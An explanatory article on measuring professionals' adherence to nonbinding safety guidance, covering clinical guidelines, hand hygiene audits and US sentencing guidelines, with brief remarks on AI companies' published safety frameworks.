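# How far professionals who value independent judgement follow nonbinding safety frameworks

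## Nonbinding frameworks, professional judgement and how adherence is counted

A nonbinding safety framework is written guidance on safe practice, with no legal penalty for not following it. Examples include clinical guidelines for doctors, advisory sentencing ranges for judges in some courts, procedures that are recommended but not compulsory for pilots, and the safety policies published by companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). People in these fields also have professional autonomy, a recognised freedom to decide a case on their own judgement, so bodies that issue guidance cannot assume that anyone will follow it. Adherence is the share of relevant cases in which professionals follow the guidance. Researchers have measured it since at least the early 1980s, mostly among doctors, and their results depend a good deal on how they count it.

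### What makes guidance nonbinding

Nonbinding guidance differs from other written rules in who can punish a breach. Courts and regulators can penalise people who break a law, a licensing body can suspend a doctor or pilot who breaches a licence condition, and an employer can discipline or dismiss staff who ignore a workplace rule, whether or not any law covers the matter. Nobody has comparable power over a practitioner who sets nonbinding guidance aside, although patients, colleagues and insurers may still want to know why.

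The clinical guideline is the standard example of a nonbinding framework. It is a recommendation, usually from a professional or public body, for a defined kind of case. The classic definition comes from *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (1990), which the Institute of Medicine, a US national advisory body, produced after a new agency created by Congress to promote guidelines asked for help with the terms. The institute's committee defined guidelines as "systematically developed statements to assist practitioner and patient decisions" about which care is appropriate in particular clinical circumstances. *Clinicians' attitudes to clinical practice guidelines* (Farquhar, Kofa and Slutsky, 2002) still used that definition. The committee wanted to convey advice or counsel, which it regarded as stronger than a suggestion but less than a criterion, because a criterion adds an element of evaluation.

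The committee collected competing definitions before settling on its own, and the National Academies volume lists them. One comes from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on screening and prevention, which in 1989 asked readers to treat its recommendations as statements about the quality of the evidence, not as standards of care. Current texts carry similar disclaimers. For example, the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of New Mexico, on its *Clinical Practice Guidelines* page, encourages doctors to base decisions on their own judgement and the most current evidence.

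A nonbinding guideline can become an employer's rule when a hospital adopts it as policy, even if the wording stays the same. Under universal precautions, for example, hospital staff wear gloves and discard needles in special containers with every patient, whether or not they know of an infection. The Institute of Medicine's *Guidelines for Clinical Practice* (1992) classes these precautions as a broad guideline and notes that institutions frequently adopt such guidelines as policy, sometimes in response to accreditation standards.

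Courts can also give a guideline some force. Farquhar and colleagues report that Britain's National Health Service agreed to treat even the guidelines it had endorsed only as aids to decision making, not as regulation. In US negligence cases, however, the informal test is what a similar doctor would do in similar circumstances. A court can therefore judge a defendant's conduct against a guideline that most clinicians accept, though probably not against one that most ignore. This happens less often than doctors fear. Guidelines played a relevant or pivotal part in proving negligence in fewer than 7% of the US cases that the review cites.

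Nonbinding guidance also varies in strength. The 1992 committee borrowed a scale from David Eddy, who calls a recommendation a standard when the case for it is so strong that only rare circumstances justify an exception. He calls it a guideline, in a narrower sense than the committee's, when it suits most patients but more exceptions are reasonable. When the evidence supports no particular course, he lists options. An adherence rate of 80% would be alarming for a standard, might be about right for a guideline in Eddy's sense, and would be meaningless for a list of options.

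A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Some have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model until stated safeguards exist. The company writes and interprets the policy, and can amend it. If a law requires the company to publish or follow such a policy, doing so is no longer voluntary, much as a guideline stops being optional for hospital staff once the hospital writes it into its rules.

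A percentage is a good measure of how far a doctor follows a guideline, because the doctor decides hundreds of similar cases under a text that somebody else wrote. It works less well for a company that keeps a pledge, because the company acts as an organisation under its own text, and the most important clause may apply once or never. A score of 95% on routine testing duties would be poor evidence that the company will honour a pause commitment. An engineer at the company may also have to follow the framework as a workplace rule, even though management is free to rewrite it. There is a similar split in hospitals, where managers can keep every promise to promote clean hands while their staff clean their hands in little more than half of the situations that call for it.

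### Why professionals claim autonomy, and why guidance came anyway

Professionals base their claim to autonomy partly on specialised knowledge and partly on the variety of the cases they meet. Staff at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tried to list the circumstances in which common procedures are appropriate. According to the 1992 Institute of Medicine report, they needed 49 criteria for gallbladder removal and 2,862 for colonoscopy. Even a list that long can miss a patient with an unusual combination of problems.

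Some clinical decisions also lack good evidence to guide them. The same committee gave the example of a widely accepted rule of thumb to transfuse blood when haemoglobin falls below 10 grams per decilitre. No rigorous research had tested how patients fare at that or any other threshold. A physician whose patient is bleeding to death from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy cannot wait for that research and has to rely on judgement.

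Personal responsibility is another reason professionals give for relying on their own judgement. The practitioner examines the patient, signs the prescription and answers to a court or licensing body if things go wrong, while the committee that wrote the guideline usually does none of this. Many professionals conclude that whoever is blamed for a decision should make it. But someone who is fully responsible for a decision can still make a worse one by refusing advice.

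The 1992 committee observed that many physicians, especially those longer in practice, resisted guidelines as a threat to the most fundamental element of their autonomy. Farquhar and colleagues pooled 30 surveys with 11,611 responses and found that a minority of clinicians, 34%, thought guidelines reduced autonomy and oversimplified medicine, while 75% called them a helpful source of advice. Medical societies had a further reason to support guidelines, because they saw rules written by doctors as a defence against closer control by payers and officials.

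Guidance came anyway because doctors were treating similar patients in very different ways and nobody could justify the differences. The 1992 report cites research on this variation going back to Wennberg and Gittelsohn in 1973. It also cites estimates that between 10% and more than 30% of the use of selected services was inappropriate, though researchers had often picked services they already suspected of overuse. Much of the political pressure came from rising costs. The earlier Institute of Medicine committee saw a cultural shift from unexamined reliance on professional judgement towards more support for that judgement and more accountability for it.

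Variation in how doctors treat the same condition undermines the claim that trained judgement reliably finds the right answer, because doctors who treat it in opposite ways cannot all be right unless their patients differ or want different things. But variation does not by itself show that the doctors who use a service most are the ones in error, as the 1990 committee pointed out. It is a good reason to write guidance down, but not to demand that everyone follow it every time. The committee accordingly listed clinical flexibility among the eight attributes of a good guideline, and any fair count of adherence has to allow for exceptions.

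### From a guideline to a percentage

The 1990 Institute of Medicine committee distinguished four terms. A guideline helps people decide, while medical review criteria are used to assess whether a particular decision was appropriate. A standard of quality sets a level, such as the minimum acceptable, and a performance measure is a method of estimating how far practice conforms to any of the other three. Someone has to translate a guideline into a measure before anyone can count adherence, and each choice in the translation can change the result.

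Suppose a guideline recommends aspirin for patients with a suspected heart attack unless there is a medical reason against it. Anyone measuring adherence first needs an indicator, meaning an act or result that someone can check. One possible indicator is "received aspirin on the day of admission". A looser one, "received aspirin at some point during the stay", will produce a rate at least as high from the same patients.

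Which doctors appear to fall short can also depend on the indicator used. *Comparison of indicators assessing the quality of drug prescribing* (2001) scored the asthma care of 181 general practitioners in the Netherlands using the doctors' own reports, their prescribing totals and individual patients' prescriptions. The totals gave clearly different results from the patient-level scores.

The counter next identifies eligible cases, which are those the guidance applies to after removing the exceptions it allows. In their review of the medical literature, *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999) accepted only studies that specified the guideline, the population, and how often or on what grounds patients should receive the service. They calculated adherence by dividing the percentage of patients who received a service by the percentage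 who should have received it.

That ratio is practical, but it compares only totals. Suppose 100 of 200 patients need aspirin. If 80 of those 100 get it, and so do 20 patients who do not need it, the ratio is 100% because 100 patients received aspirin and 100 should have. Adherence among the patients who needed it is 80%. Detecting this difference requires checking each patient's need against the treatment they received.

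Exceptions must be counted with the same care. In a second invented hospital, 200 patients arrive with a suspected heart attack and 110 receive aspirin. Of the 90 who do not, 30 have a valid reason, such as an allergy. The adherence rate depends on how those 30 patients are classified.

| How the counter treats exceptions | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (crude adherence) | 110 ÷ 200 | 55% |
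| Removes the 30 from the total (adjusted adherence) | 110 ÷ 170 | 65% |
| Treats the 30 as successes | 140 ÷ 200 | 70% |
| Accepts 60 exceptions instead of 30 and removes them | 110 ÷ 140 | 79% |

The crude rate measures the share of patients who got the treatment. The adjusted rate is fairer to the doctors, and it matches the definition of adherence as a share of eligible cases. It leaves 60 departures, meaning eligible cases in which the doctor did not follow the guidance, by choice or by oversight. Some may be overrides, where the doctor saw the recommendation and deliberately did something else, but the percentage does not distinguish overrides from lapses of memory. The last row of the table shows that if the people under audit also decide what counts as a valid exception, they can raise their score by 14 percentage points without treating any patient differently, so an auditor should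 check a sample of the exceptions.

When guidance has several steps, adherence can be counted by step or by patient, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, staff carry out each one 90% of the time, and missing one step doesn't change the chance of missing another. The chance that a patient receives all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. Across 100 patients, staff would complete about 900 of the 1,000 steps, but only about 35 patients would receive the whole procedure. A report could accurately give the ward's adherence as either 90% or 35%. To complete all ten steps for 90% of patients, staff would have to perform each one about 99% of the time.

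Treating lapses as independent is a strong assumption, because real lapses often occur together. If all 100 missed steps fell on the same ten patients, 90% of patients would receive every step, but if each patient missed one step, none would. The average step rate is 90% in both cases, so readers need a separate figure for how many patients received complete care. This all-steps figure is the better guide to safety when one lapse can spoil the rest, as in keeping an operation sterile, but it is too harsh when each step helps on its own.

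### Self-reports, records and observers

Researchers must still decide what to accept as proof that somebody followed the guidance, and the easiest method is to ask. Adams and colleagues found 326 studies of guideline adherence published between 1980 and 1996, and by 1995 (1985 in the abstract) 41% of such studies relied on self-report alone. Only 20 studies used both self-reports and a more objective measure, such as medical records, prescriptions or visits by trained actors posing as patients, and the reviewers could match the two measures in only ten of those.

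In 87% of the 37 comparisons from the ten studies, clinicians reported higher adherence than the objective measure showed. The median overestimate was 27 percentage points, so a group that reported 80% adherence with a gap of that size would actually be at about 53%. The reviewers noted that this error is larger than the improvement many guideline programmes achieve, and they urged journal editors to stop accepting self-report as the only measure.

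Forgetfulness alone would produce errors in both directions, so the reviewers suspected that clinicians give the answer they think they should give. The five comparisons that found no overestimate fit this explanation fairly well. Two came from a study in Pakistan whose general practitioners appeared not to know the guidelines, and people are unlikely to exaggerate how closely they follow a rule they don't know. The other three came from one study of sexually transmitted disease. An AI company's account of how it followed its safety framework is also a self-report and deserves the same caution.

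Ten studies is a small sample, and records measure adherence imperfectly. *Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines* compared patients' charts with checklists from actors posing as patients and with doctors' answers to written cases. The overall score for preventive care was 46% on the charts and 72% with the other methods, because doctors did things they never wrote down. Some of the 27-point gap reported by Adams and colleagues may therefore reflect poor record-keeping. They acknowledged the problem but doubted that it explained the whole gap, since they had used several kinds of objective measure. Charts can also overstate adherence when staff tick a box for a step they skipped, which is one form of paper compliance.

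Watching people at work avoids the gaps in memory and paperwork but introduces bias, because people behave differently when they know they are being watched. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect and have studied it closely in hand hygiene, where conditions favour it. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect depends on frequent opportunities to observe, a low starting rate of adherence and an easy action.

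Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system to log every use of soap and alcohol rub in two hospital units for eight months and to track where the hospital's auditors were. Dispensers within sight of an auditor were used 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time and 1.07 for the visible dispensers the week before. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors arrived, so it is unlikely that they had simply arrived during a busy period. Use inside patient rooms did not change significantly. The system did not record how many times staff should have cleaned their hands, so a threefold rise in dispenser use does not mean that adherence tripled.

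The better evidence on adherence itself comes from a teaching hospital in Taiwan. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) used 38 observers whom staff could recognise and 93 covert ones, mostly medical students on rotation, and gave both groups nearly the same training. Both groups recorded whether staff cleaned their hands when the World Health Organization recommends it, such as before touching a patient. The researchers then matched 3,047 open observations with covert ones by department, occupation, place and time of day.

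| Staff or setting | Openly watched | Covertly watched | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched pairs | 78.2% | 54.6% | 23.6 |
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

The overall gap is close to the one Adams and colleagues found for self-reports, but the rows for nurses and physicians are more troubling. Nurses lead physicians by 16 points under open observation but trail them slightly under covert observation. A manager with only the official audit would have sent the training to the wrong group, or at least had no good reason for the choice. The covert figures also have weaknesses. The students worked from memory, using a code to hold two or three observations in mind before writing them down, and the hospital paid them a small sum for each observation. Neither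 seems enough to produce a gap between open and covert figures of 30 points for nurses and 11 for physicians.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports on an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Human observers and electronic sensors recorded similar compliance rates when both were counting, at 56.3% and 51.0% respectively in the first phase and 64.7% and 70.6% in the second. When no human observer was present, the sensors recorded 40.3% over more than 26,000 opportunities. The observers counted fairly well, and the rates differed mainly because staff behaved differently when watched.

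Staff quickly notice audits. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, an infection-control specialist described a nurse getting up to warn colleagues: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Student auditors stayed anonymous for about a month. With some effort, researchers can limit how much observation changes behaviour. For the trial in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, the team gave its covert observers a cover story and kept each session to 15 minutes, because earlier work suggested that adherence starts to rise after about that long. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared human auditors with electronic monitoring and found that the increase also fades.

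Electronic counting is continuous, but a dispenser that only logs its own use doesn't record whether a nurse was about to touch a patient or had just walked past the door. Trained observers can judge all the recommended moments for hand hygiene, so specialists still treat direct observation as the reference method despite its known bias.

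## How often doctors follow clinical guidelines

Three large reviews of medical records in the United States and Australia found that patients received 55%, 57% and 60% of the care that clinical guidelines recommend. The rates were similar even though the studies covered different countries, age groups and illnesses. But rates for single conditions ranged from about 10% to 90%, so the overall rate is a poor predictor of how often doctors follow any one recommendation.

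### Three large record reviews

*The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) found that participants received 54.9% of recommended care. Between 1998 and 2000, the researchers telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas, asked about their health and, with written consent, collected their medical records for the previous two years. They obtained at least one record for 6,712 people. Trained nurses checked the records against 439 indicators covering 30 conditions and preventive care, such as whether a patient with a broken hip received antibiotics on the day of the repair operation. Physicians at RAND had drafted the indicators from national guidelines and the medical literature, and expert panels had kept only those with a median validity rating of at least 7 out of 9. Participants were eligible for an item of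 recommended care 98,649 times in total.

*CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) adapted this method for Australia and added rural and remote areas. Nurses read the 2009–2010 records of 1,154 adults at practices and hospitals, and scored the care against 522 indicators for 22 conditions. Care followed guidelines at 57% of 35,573 eligible encounters.

In a later study, CareTrack Kids, Braithwaite, Hibbert and colleagues checked the records of 6,689 children aged 15 and under against 479 indicators for 17 conditions. They estimated adherence at 59.8% (*Quality of Health Care for Children in Australia, 2012-2013*, 2018).

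| Review | Patients | Indicators | Overall rate | Lowest condition | Highest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGlynn and colleagues | 6,712 US adults | 439 | 54.9% | Alcohol dependence, 10.5% | Senile cataract, 78.7% |
| Runciman and colleagues | 1,154 Australian adults | 522 | 57% | Alcohol dependence, 13% | Coronary artery disease, 90% |
| Braithwaite and colleagues | 6,689 Australian children | 479 | 59.8% | Tonsillitis, 43.5% | Autism, 88.8% |

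Weak or tentative advice does not explain these rates. In the children's study, the researchers excluded recommendations that used words such as "may" or "could", and asked experts whether each of the rest was a fair standard for care in 2012 and 2013. But firm wording does not guarantee good evidence, and for 74% of the indicators the guidelines gave no evidence level or strength of recommendation.

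The doctors under review also had little say in some of the standards. Runciman and colleagues sent draft indicators to 319 experts, and 45 replied. None of the 69 people they approached as general practitioners replied, although general practices supplied about two thirds of the eligible encounters. *A dog walking on its hind legs?*, a commentary on the study, praised the attempt but described getting nearly every clinician to agree on indicators that lack good evidence as virtually impossible. A general practitioner who scored 57% might reasonably dispute some of the marks they lost.

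Low participation is another weakness. The US sample contained 37% of the eligible adults, and they used health care more than nonparticipants did, so the survey may have missed some neglected patients. More than half of the Australian providers named by adult patients refused access to their records. Braithwaite and colleagues recruited 92% of the hospitals they approached but only about a quarter of the general practitioners and paediatricians, as far as they could tell from surviving correspondence. Practices that let auditors in are probably better than those that refuse, in which case the true rates are somewhat lower than the published ones.

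### Differences between tasks, conditions and providers

How often doctors follow a guideline depends in large part on what it asks them to do. In the US review, patients received 68.6% of the recommended medication and 61.7% of the recommended laboratory tests and scans. Doctors asked the recommended history questions, such as whether the patient drinks or smokes, 43.4% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 18.3%, for counselling and education, which includes telling smokers with chronic lung disease to quit.

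Alcohol dependence had the lowest score in both adult studies, and care for it depends heavily on asking questions and making referrals. The scores are imprecise. McGlynn and colleagues had only five indicators for it, and the Australian figure of 13% has a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 43%.

Doctors also missed well-known treatments that take little time. US patients with coronary artery disease received 68% of recommended care overall, well above the average. Yet among suitable patients who had had a heart attack, 61% received aspirin and 45% received beta-blockers, both of which reduce the risk of death afterwards. In Australia, clinicians responded appropriately at only 5% of 40 encounters with patients whose blood pressure was dangerously high. Surgical patients received preventive antibiotics at the recommended time in 16% of cases, and poor timing loses much of the drugs' benefit.

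Adherence can differ widely between recommendations for the same illness. *Management of fever in Australian children* breaks down the results for one condition from the children's review. Overall adherence for fever care was 53.5%, but it ranged from 14.7% to 98.1% across the 33 indicators with enough data. Adherence also varies with the setting. Among children with asthma, 92% of those leaving hospital after an attack had a written plan for managing the next one, compared with 47% of all those taking preventive medicine. The plan is much the same in both cases, but a hospital discharge is an obvious occasion to hand it over.

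Doctors follow prohibitions in guidelines far more often than positive instructions. Researchers call the failure to give recommended care underuse, and the delivery of unnecessary or harmful care overuse. Braithwaite and colleagues found 87.2% adherence to indicators that guard against overuse and 56.2% to those that guard against underuse. McGlynn and colleagues, who reported failures rather than adherence, put underuse at 46.3% and overuse at 11.3%. *Guideline adherence in the management of head injury in Australian children* provides the clearest examples. When the guidance warned against it, doctors avoided inserting a breathing tube through the nose in 100% of cases and a feeding tube through the nose in 99.7%.

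A doctor can comply with a prohibition by doing nothing, and may never have considered the treatment. Prohibitions are harder to follow when a worried parent wants something done. Doctors went against the guidance by prescribing acid-suppressing drugs at the first visit to an estimated 41% of healthy, thriving infants with reflux who were irritable or crying, although that estimate rests on only 92 assessments. Only 49 of the 479 children's indicators concerned overuse, so the overall compliance rate of 59.8% mainly measures whether doctors took recommended actions, and the same doctors would have had a higher rate if more of the indicators had been prohibitions.

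Adherence varied almost as widely between providers as between conditions. Among the 39 Australian providers with more than 300 eligible encounters each, it ranged from 32% to 86%. These providers treated different mixes of patients, so the figures are not a fair ranking, but a national average is clearly no substitute for measuring adherence at a particular clinic.

### Care that staff gave but did not record

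With few exceptions, the three reviews counted a recommended step as missed if the nurses found no evidence of it in the record. This can produce large errors. Among elderly patients in the US review, 15% had an influenza vaccination noted in any chart, but 85% said they had received one. McGlynn and colleagues therefore supplemented the records with patients' answers for vaccination and a few other items, but they had only the chart for most of the 439 indicators.

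The US study's researchers estimated that another method might have raised their scores by as much as 10 percentage points, because actors posing as patients had reported about that much more care than the charts contained. That figure could be too high, because when researchers compared actors' reports with audio recordings, about two thirds of the disagreements were cases in which the actor reported care that the recording did not confirm. It could also be too low, because the comparison of charts and actors described earlier found a gap of 26 points for preventive care, which made up more than half of the eligible items in the US study.

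Medical records are especially likely to miss history-taking, because a doctor can ask a question, hear a reassuring answer and write nothing down. History questions account for more than a third of the US total. Excluding them would raise the overall rate from about 55% to about 62%, according to a rough calculation from the published counts that ignores the survey's weighting.

Missing records have the opposite effect for prohibitions. A nurse who finds no mention of a forbidden treatment scores the case as adherent, even if a doctor gave the treatment without recording it. Some of the 31-point gap between the two kinds of indicator in the children's study may therefore come from the scoring, though most of it is unlikely to, since prescriptions are usually recorded.

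Reviewers also have to decide how much they may infer. Runciman and colleagues found that clinicians used four formal tools for assessing a patient's risk, such as a pneumonia severity score, in 1% of eligible cases. But an experienced doctor may well judge the risk without filling in a form. Some of the nurses who acted as reviewers assumed that if a patient had received the right treatment to prevent blood clots, somebody had assessed the risk. Others pointed out that hospitals with a risk form in their admission papers gave the treatment more reliably. The nurses' trainer checked 2,416 of their decisions and disagreed with 10%, and disputes about what to infer were among the main causes.

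### Hand hygiene

Hand hygiene avoids many of these difficulties. The rule is simple and has few exceptions, and observers can see whether staff follow it. The advice is also hard to dismiss as poorly founded. *Not in their hands only*, a paper on responsibility for hospital infections, quotes the World Health Organization's view that hand hygiene is the most important of the standard precautions against spreading micro-organisms.

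Healthcare staff skip recommended hand cleaning more often than not. Erasmus and colleagues pooled 96 studies from industrialised countries in *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines* (2010) and found a median adherence rate of 40%. The rate was 32% for physicians and 48% for nurses. It was 21% before contact with a patient and 47% afterwards. Staff may clean their hands more often afterwards partly because this also protects them, whereas cleaning beforehand mainly protects the patient.

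The 40% median may understate compliance on a typical ward, because about two thirds of the studies took place in intensive care units, where rates were 30% to 40%, compared with 50% to 60% in other settings. But the review included both self-reported and observed rates, and both tend to exceed what staff do when nobody is watching. Erasmus and colleagues also judged the studies' methods to be generally weak.

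Newer counts of hand hygiene adherence vary widely between hospitals. *Health Care Workers' Adherence to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Emergency Surgical Room* (2022) reports 41.3% in one hospital, almost exactly the older median, and cites a 2020 study in northern Nigeria that found 31% overall and 15.4% among doctors. At a teaching hospital in Ethiopia, *Utilizing the SEIPS model to guide hand hygiene interventions* (2021) recorded 9.4% before an improvement programme and 72.1% after it. After the programme, staff cleaned their hands before 53.8% of patient contacts and after 79.2% of them. The covert observers in Taiwan, who avoided most of the observation effect, recorded about 55%.

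These are single hospitals, so they cannot establish a worldwide trend, but the problem clearly persists. *Combating Healthcare-Associated Infections in Modern Hospitals* (2025), a review mainly about nanotechnology, mentions numerous studies with adherence rates below 50%. Staff in these studies knew the rule and did not oppose it, so low adherence alone does not show that professionals reject the guidance.

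### Whether adherence lasts and whether it has risen

A hospital that raises adherence with a programme may lose the gain once the programme ends. Ament, de Groot and colleagues (2015), in *Sustainability of professionals’ adherence to clinical practice guidelines in medical care*, looked for studies that had measured adherence again more than a year after such a programme ended. They screened 4,219 items, excluded studies that used only self-reports, and were left with 14 studies containing 18 evaluations. The later measurements were taken an average of 2.6 years after the programme ended, and at most seven years after.

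Staff fully sustained adherence in seven of the 18 evaluations and did not sustain it in six. Four had mixed results, usually because staff maintained adherence to one guideline or recommendation but not another, and one was unclear. When the reviewers lowered the threshold from full maintenance to 90%, nine evaluations passed and three failed, so some of the declines were small.

"Sustained" here means that adherence stayed at the level it had reached just after the programme, so a hospital that rose from 30% to 50% and stayed there would count as a success. Some declines may have been justified, because doctors who follow an updated guideline will score badly against the old one. Almost none of the studies checked for this. Ament and colleagues rated all 14 as having a high risk of bias and declined to draw a firm conclusion. Their evidence suggests that, without continued effort, a gain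 has roughly an even chance of shrinking within a few years.

The three record reviews make it hard to identify a trend in ordinary care, outside special programmes, because each covered a different group of patients and used different indicators. *How Good Is the Quality of Health Care in the United States?* (Schuster, McGlynn and Brook, 1998), an earlier summary of about a decade of US studies, reported that on average 50% of people received recommended preventive care, 70% received recommended care for acute illness and 60% for chronic illness. The rates in the later record reviews all fall within this range.

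*The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2024) applied the CareTrack approach to more recent care, given in homes for older people between March and May 2021. Nurses checked the records of 294 residents in 25 homes against 236 indicators and found 53.2% adherence (95% confidence interval 48.6% to 57.7%). Adherence again varied widely by condition, from 12.2% for depression to 81.3% for bladder and bowel care. It was also again higher for instructions not to do something (91.6%) than for instructions to do something (52.0%).

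The homes' records show that when residents had symptoms of a urinary infection, staff took a urine sample within 24 hours in 92% of cases but made a full clinical assessment before the diagnosis in only 23.5%. Without that assessment, a urine test is unreliable in frail older people and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, so an audit that counted only samples would have overstated how well staff followed the guideline.

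The lower overall figure does not show that adherence has fallen since the earlier Australian studies. These homes depend mostly on less skilled care workers, and only about a quarter of their staff are nurses. The residents also had many more conditions than the patients in the adult surveys. The sample came from one state and left out private homes, where adherence may be lower. Hibbert and colleagues were also more lenient in one respect, because they counted a case as adherent when a resident refused care or the reviewers saw a good reason not to follow the guidance.

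Adherence may have improved for particular practices even if the averages have barely changed. Runciman and colleagues found that Australian clinicians monitored long-term blood sugar as recommended in 75% of diabetes cases, compared with 24% in the US study a decade earlier. For pneumonia, adherence was 52% in Australia and 39% in the US. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of time from differences between the two countries, and it is unclear how closely the indicators matched. For the same reasons, these reviews cannot show whether overall adherence rose between the late 1990s and 2021.

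### A starting estimate

A reasonable starting estimate is that clinicians follow between half and two thirds of a broad set of recommendations. The recorded rates are 53% to 60%, and the range extends higher to allow for care that staff gave but did not record. Someone who needs a single number could use 60%.

Doctors could plausibly follow a specific rule anywhere from about 10% to 90% of the time, and narrowing that range requires some knowledge of what the rule involves. Clinicians may follow a prohibition at least 90% of the time if they have little reason to break it. Rates for advising patients and asking routine questions can fall below 45%, at least according to written records. For a small precaution that staff must repeat many times a day, the hand hygiene studies suggest a rate of 40% to 55% in an ordinary hospital when nobody is watching, and far lower in some hospitals. Sound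 local measurements should replace any of these figures.

The estimate is a share of recommendations, so it does not show how many patients received all the care they should have. It also does not separate justified departures from mistakes, except where the indicators already allowed for exceptions. It describes two wealthy countries, and most of the data are more than a decade old. The data come from common conditions, because any record review needs enough cases to calculate a rate. Runciman and colleagues left out conditions that too few patients had. Adherence in rare emergencies, when a single departure may matter most, could be much higher or lower than 60%.

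## How often judges, pilots and software developers follow advisory rules

Adherence in medicine averages half to two thirds, but it varies much more widely between professions. US federal judges sentence within the recommended range in about half of cases, while judges in Virginia agree with their state's voluntary guidelines in about 80%. Airline crews follow a company rule to abandon unstable landing approaches in about 3% of cases. These rates differ partly because behaviour differs and partly because each organisation counts adherence differently.

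### Federal judges since Booker

The US federal sentencing guidelines recommend a range of punishment for each combination of offence and criminal record. According to the website PolicyRisk, the sentencing table has 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. The guidelines were mandatory from 1987 until 12 January 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which is responsible for the guidelines, then began publishing quarterly data on the sentences courts were imposing.

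Judges are free to sentence outside the guidelines, but they still cannot ignore them. A court must work out the guideline range before passing sentence, and a judge who goes outside it must give reasons on a standard form.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* covers 66,036 cases from fiscal 2025, about 99% of that year's total. Judges sentenced within the guideline range in 51.5% of them. This is a rough measure of how often judges follow the guidelines, because the guidelines expressly allow some sentences outside the range.

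Federal courts call a sentence outside the guideline range a "departure" if the guidelines manual provides the grounds for it. The most common ground is that the defendant gave prosecutors substantial help against somebody else. Courts call a sentence outside the range on any other ground a "variance". The adherence rate depends heavily on how one counts departures and variances.

| How the counter treats sentences outside the range | Calculation | Rate |
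|---|---|---|
| Counts them all as failures | 33,979 ÷ 66,036 | 51.5% |
| Removes departures that the manual allows | 33,979 ÷ 54,556 | 62.3% |
| Counts those departures as successes | 45,459 ÷ 66,036 | 68.8% |
| Counts as successes all sentences below the range that the prosecution sought or agreed to | 50,615 ÷ 66,036 | 76.6% |

The 62.3% figure for adjusted adherence depends on whether a judge called a sentence a departure or a variance. The National Law Review reports that courts increasingly used variances instead of departures, partly because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a variance does not require advance notice to the parties. Two judges could therefore give the same sentence for much the same reason, but only the one who called it a departure would count as having stayed within the manual.

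Prosecutors also account for many of the sentences outside the guideline range. They sought or agreed to a sentence below it in 25.2% of all cases. Judges went below the range without that support in 18.6% of cases and above it in 4.8%. Judges therefore rejected the guidelines on their own initiative in 23.4% of cases.

The share of sentences within the guideline range rose from 48.6% in 2016 to 51.4% in 2019, fell to 41.9% in 2022 and recovered to 51.5% in 2025. The guidelines were advisory throughout, so a change in their legal force cannot explain the swing of almost ten percentage points.

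A change in the mix of crimes might explain part of it. In fiscal 2025, judges sentenced within the range in 69.8% of immigration cases and 40.3% of all other cases. The rate for drug trafficking was 29.0%, partly because nearly a fifth of those defendants received a reduction for helping prosecutors. Immigration cases made up 38% of the total. If they had made up 25%, and the rates for immigration and other cases had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 48%. The yearly series does not separate the crimes, so the size of this effect in earlier years is uncertain. The series also begins 11 years after *Booker*, so it cannot show how much adherence changed when the guidelines became advisory.

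Rates differ widely between courts. Judges sentenced within the range in 11.8% of cases in the Northern District of California and 76.4% in the Western District of Texas. Rates can differ widely even within one state, as in Georgia, where the rate was 35.1% in the northern district and 75.0% in the southern one.

In the Southern District of California, only 27.4% of sentences fell within the guideline range, mostly because of how prosecutors handle a large volume of cases. Another 48.1% were reductions under an early disposition programme, which rewards defendants who plead guilty quickly. Differences between districts are therefore not a measure of how independent the judges are. District totals also cannot show whether *Booker* widened the differences between individual judges. Testing that would require comparing judges in the same courthouse who receive similar cases, before and after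 the ruling.

### Virginia's voluntary guidelines

Judges in Virginia appear to follow their guidelines far more closely. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that sentences agreed with the guidelines in 81.4% of 17,867 felony cases from fiscal 2025. Judges were more lenient than the guidelines in 9.6% of cases and more severe in 9%. The rate of agreement has stayed near 80% for more than a decade.

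Judges do not have to follow the sentencing recommendation, but some of the procedure is compulsory, as in the federal courts. State law requires a completed guidelines worksheet in every felony case the guidelines cover. The judge must state in court that he or she has reviewed the worksheet, and must give a written reason for any sentence outside the recommendation.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission defines agreement with its guidelines generously. It generally accepts a sentence within 5% of the recommended range, and it usually accepts time already served in jail when the guidelines recommend probation or a short jail term. It compares the recommendation with the effective sentence, which its *Sentencing Guidelines Data* page defines as the total minus any time the judge suspends. A ten-year sentence with eight years suspended therefore counts as two years.

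The most important allowance, which dates from July 2021, lowers the bottom of the range if the judge finds that the defendant gave substantial assistance, accepted responsibility or expressed remorse. A minimum of three years or less falls to zero, and a longer minimum falls by half. Judges used this option in 17.8% of cases. In just over half of those, or about 9% of all cases, the sentence agreed with the guidelines only because the minimum was lowered. Without the option, the concurrence rate would have been about 72%.

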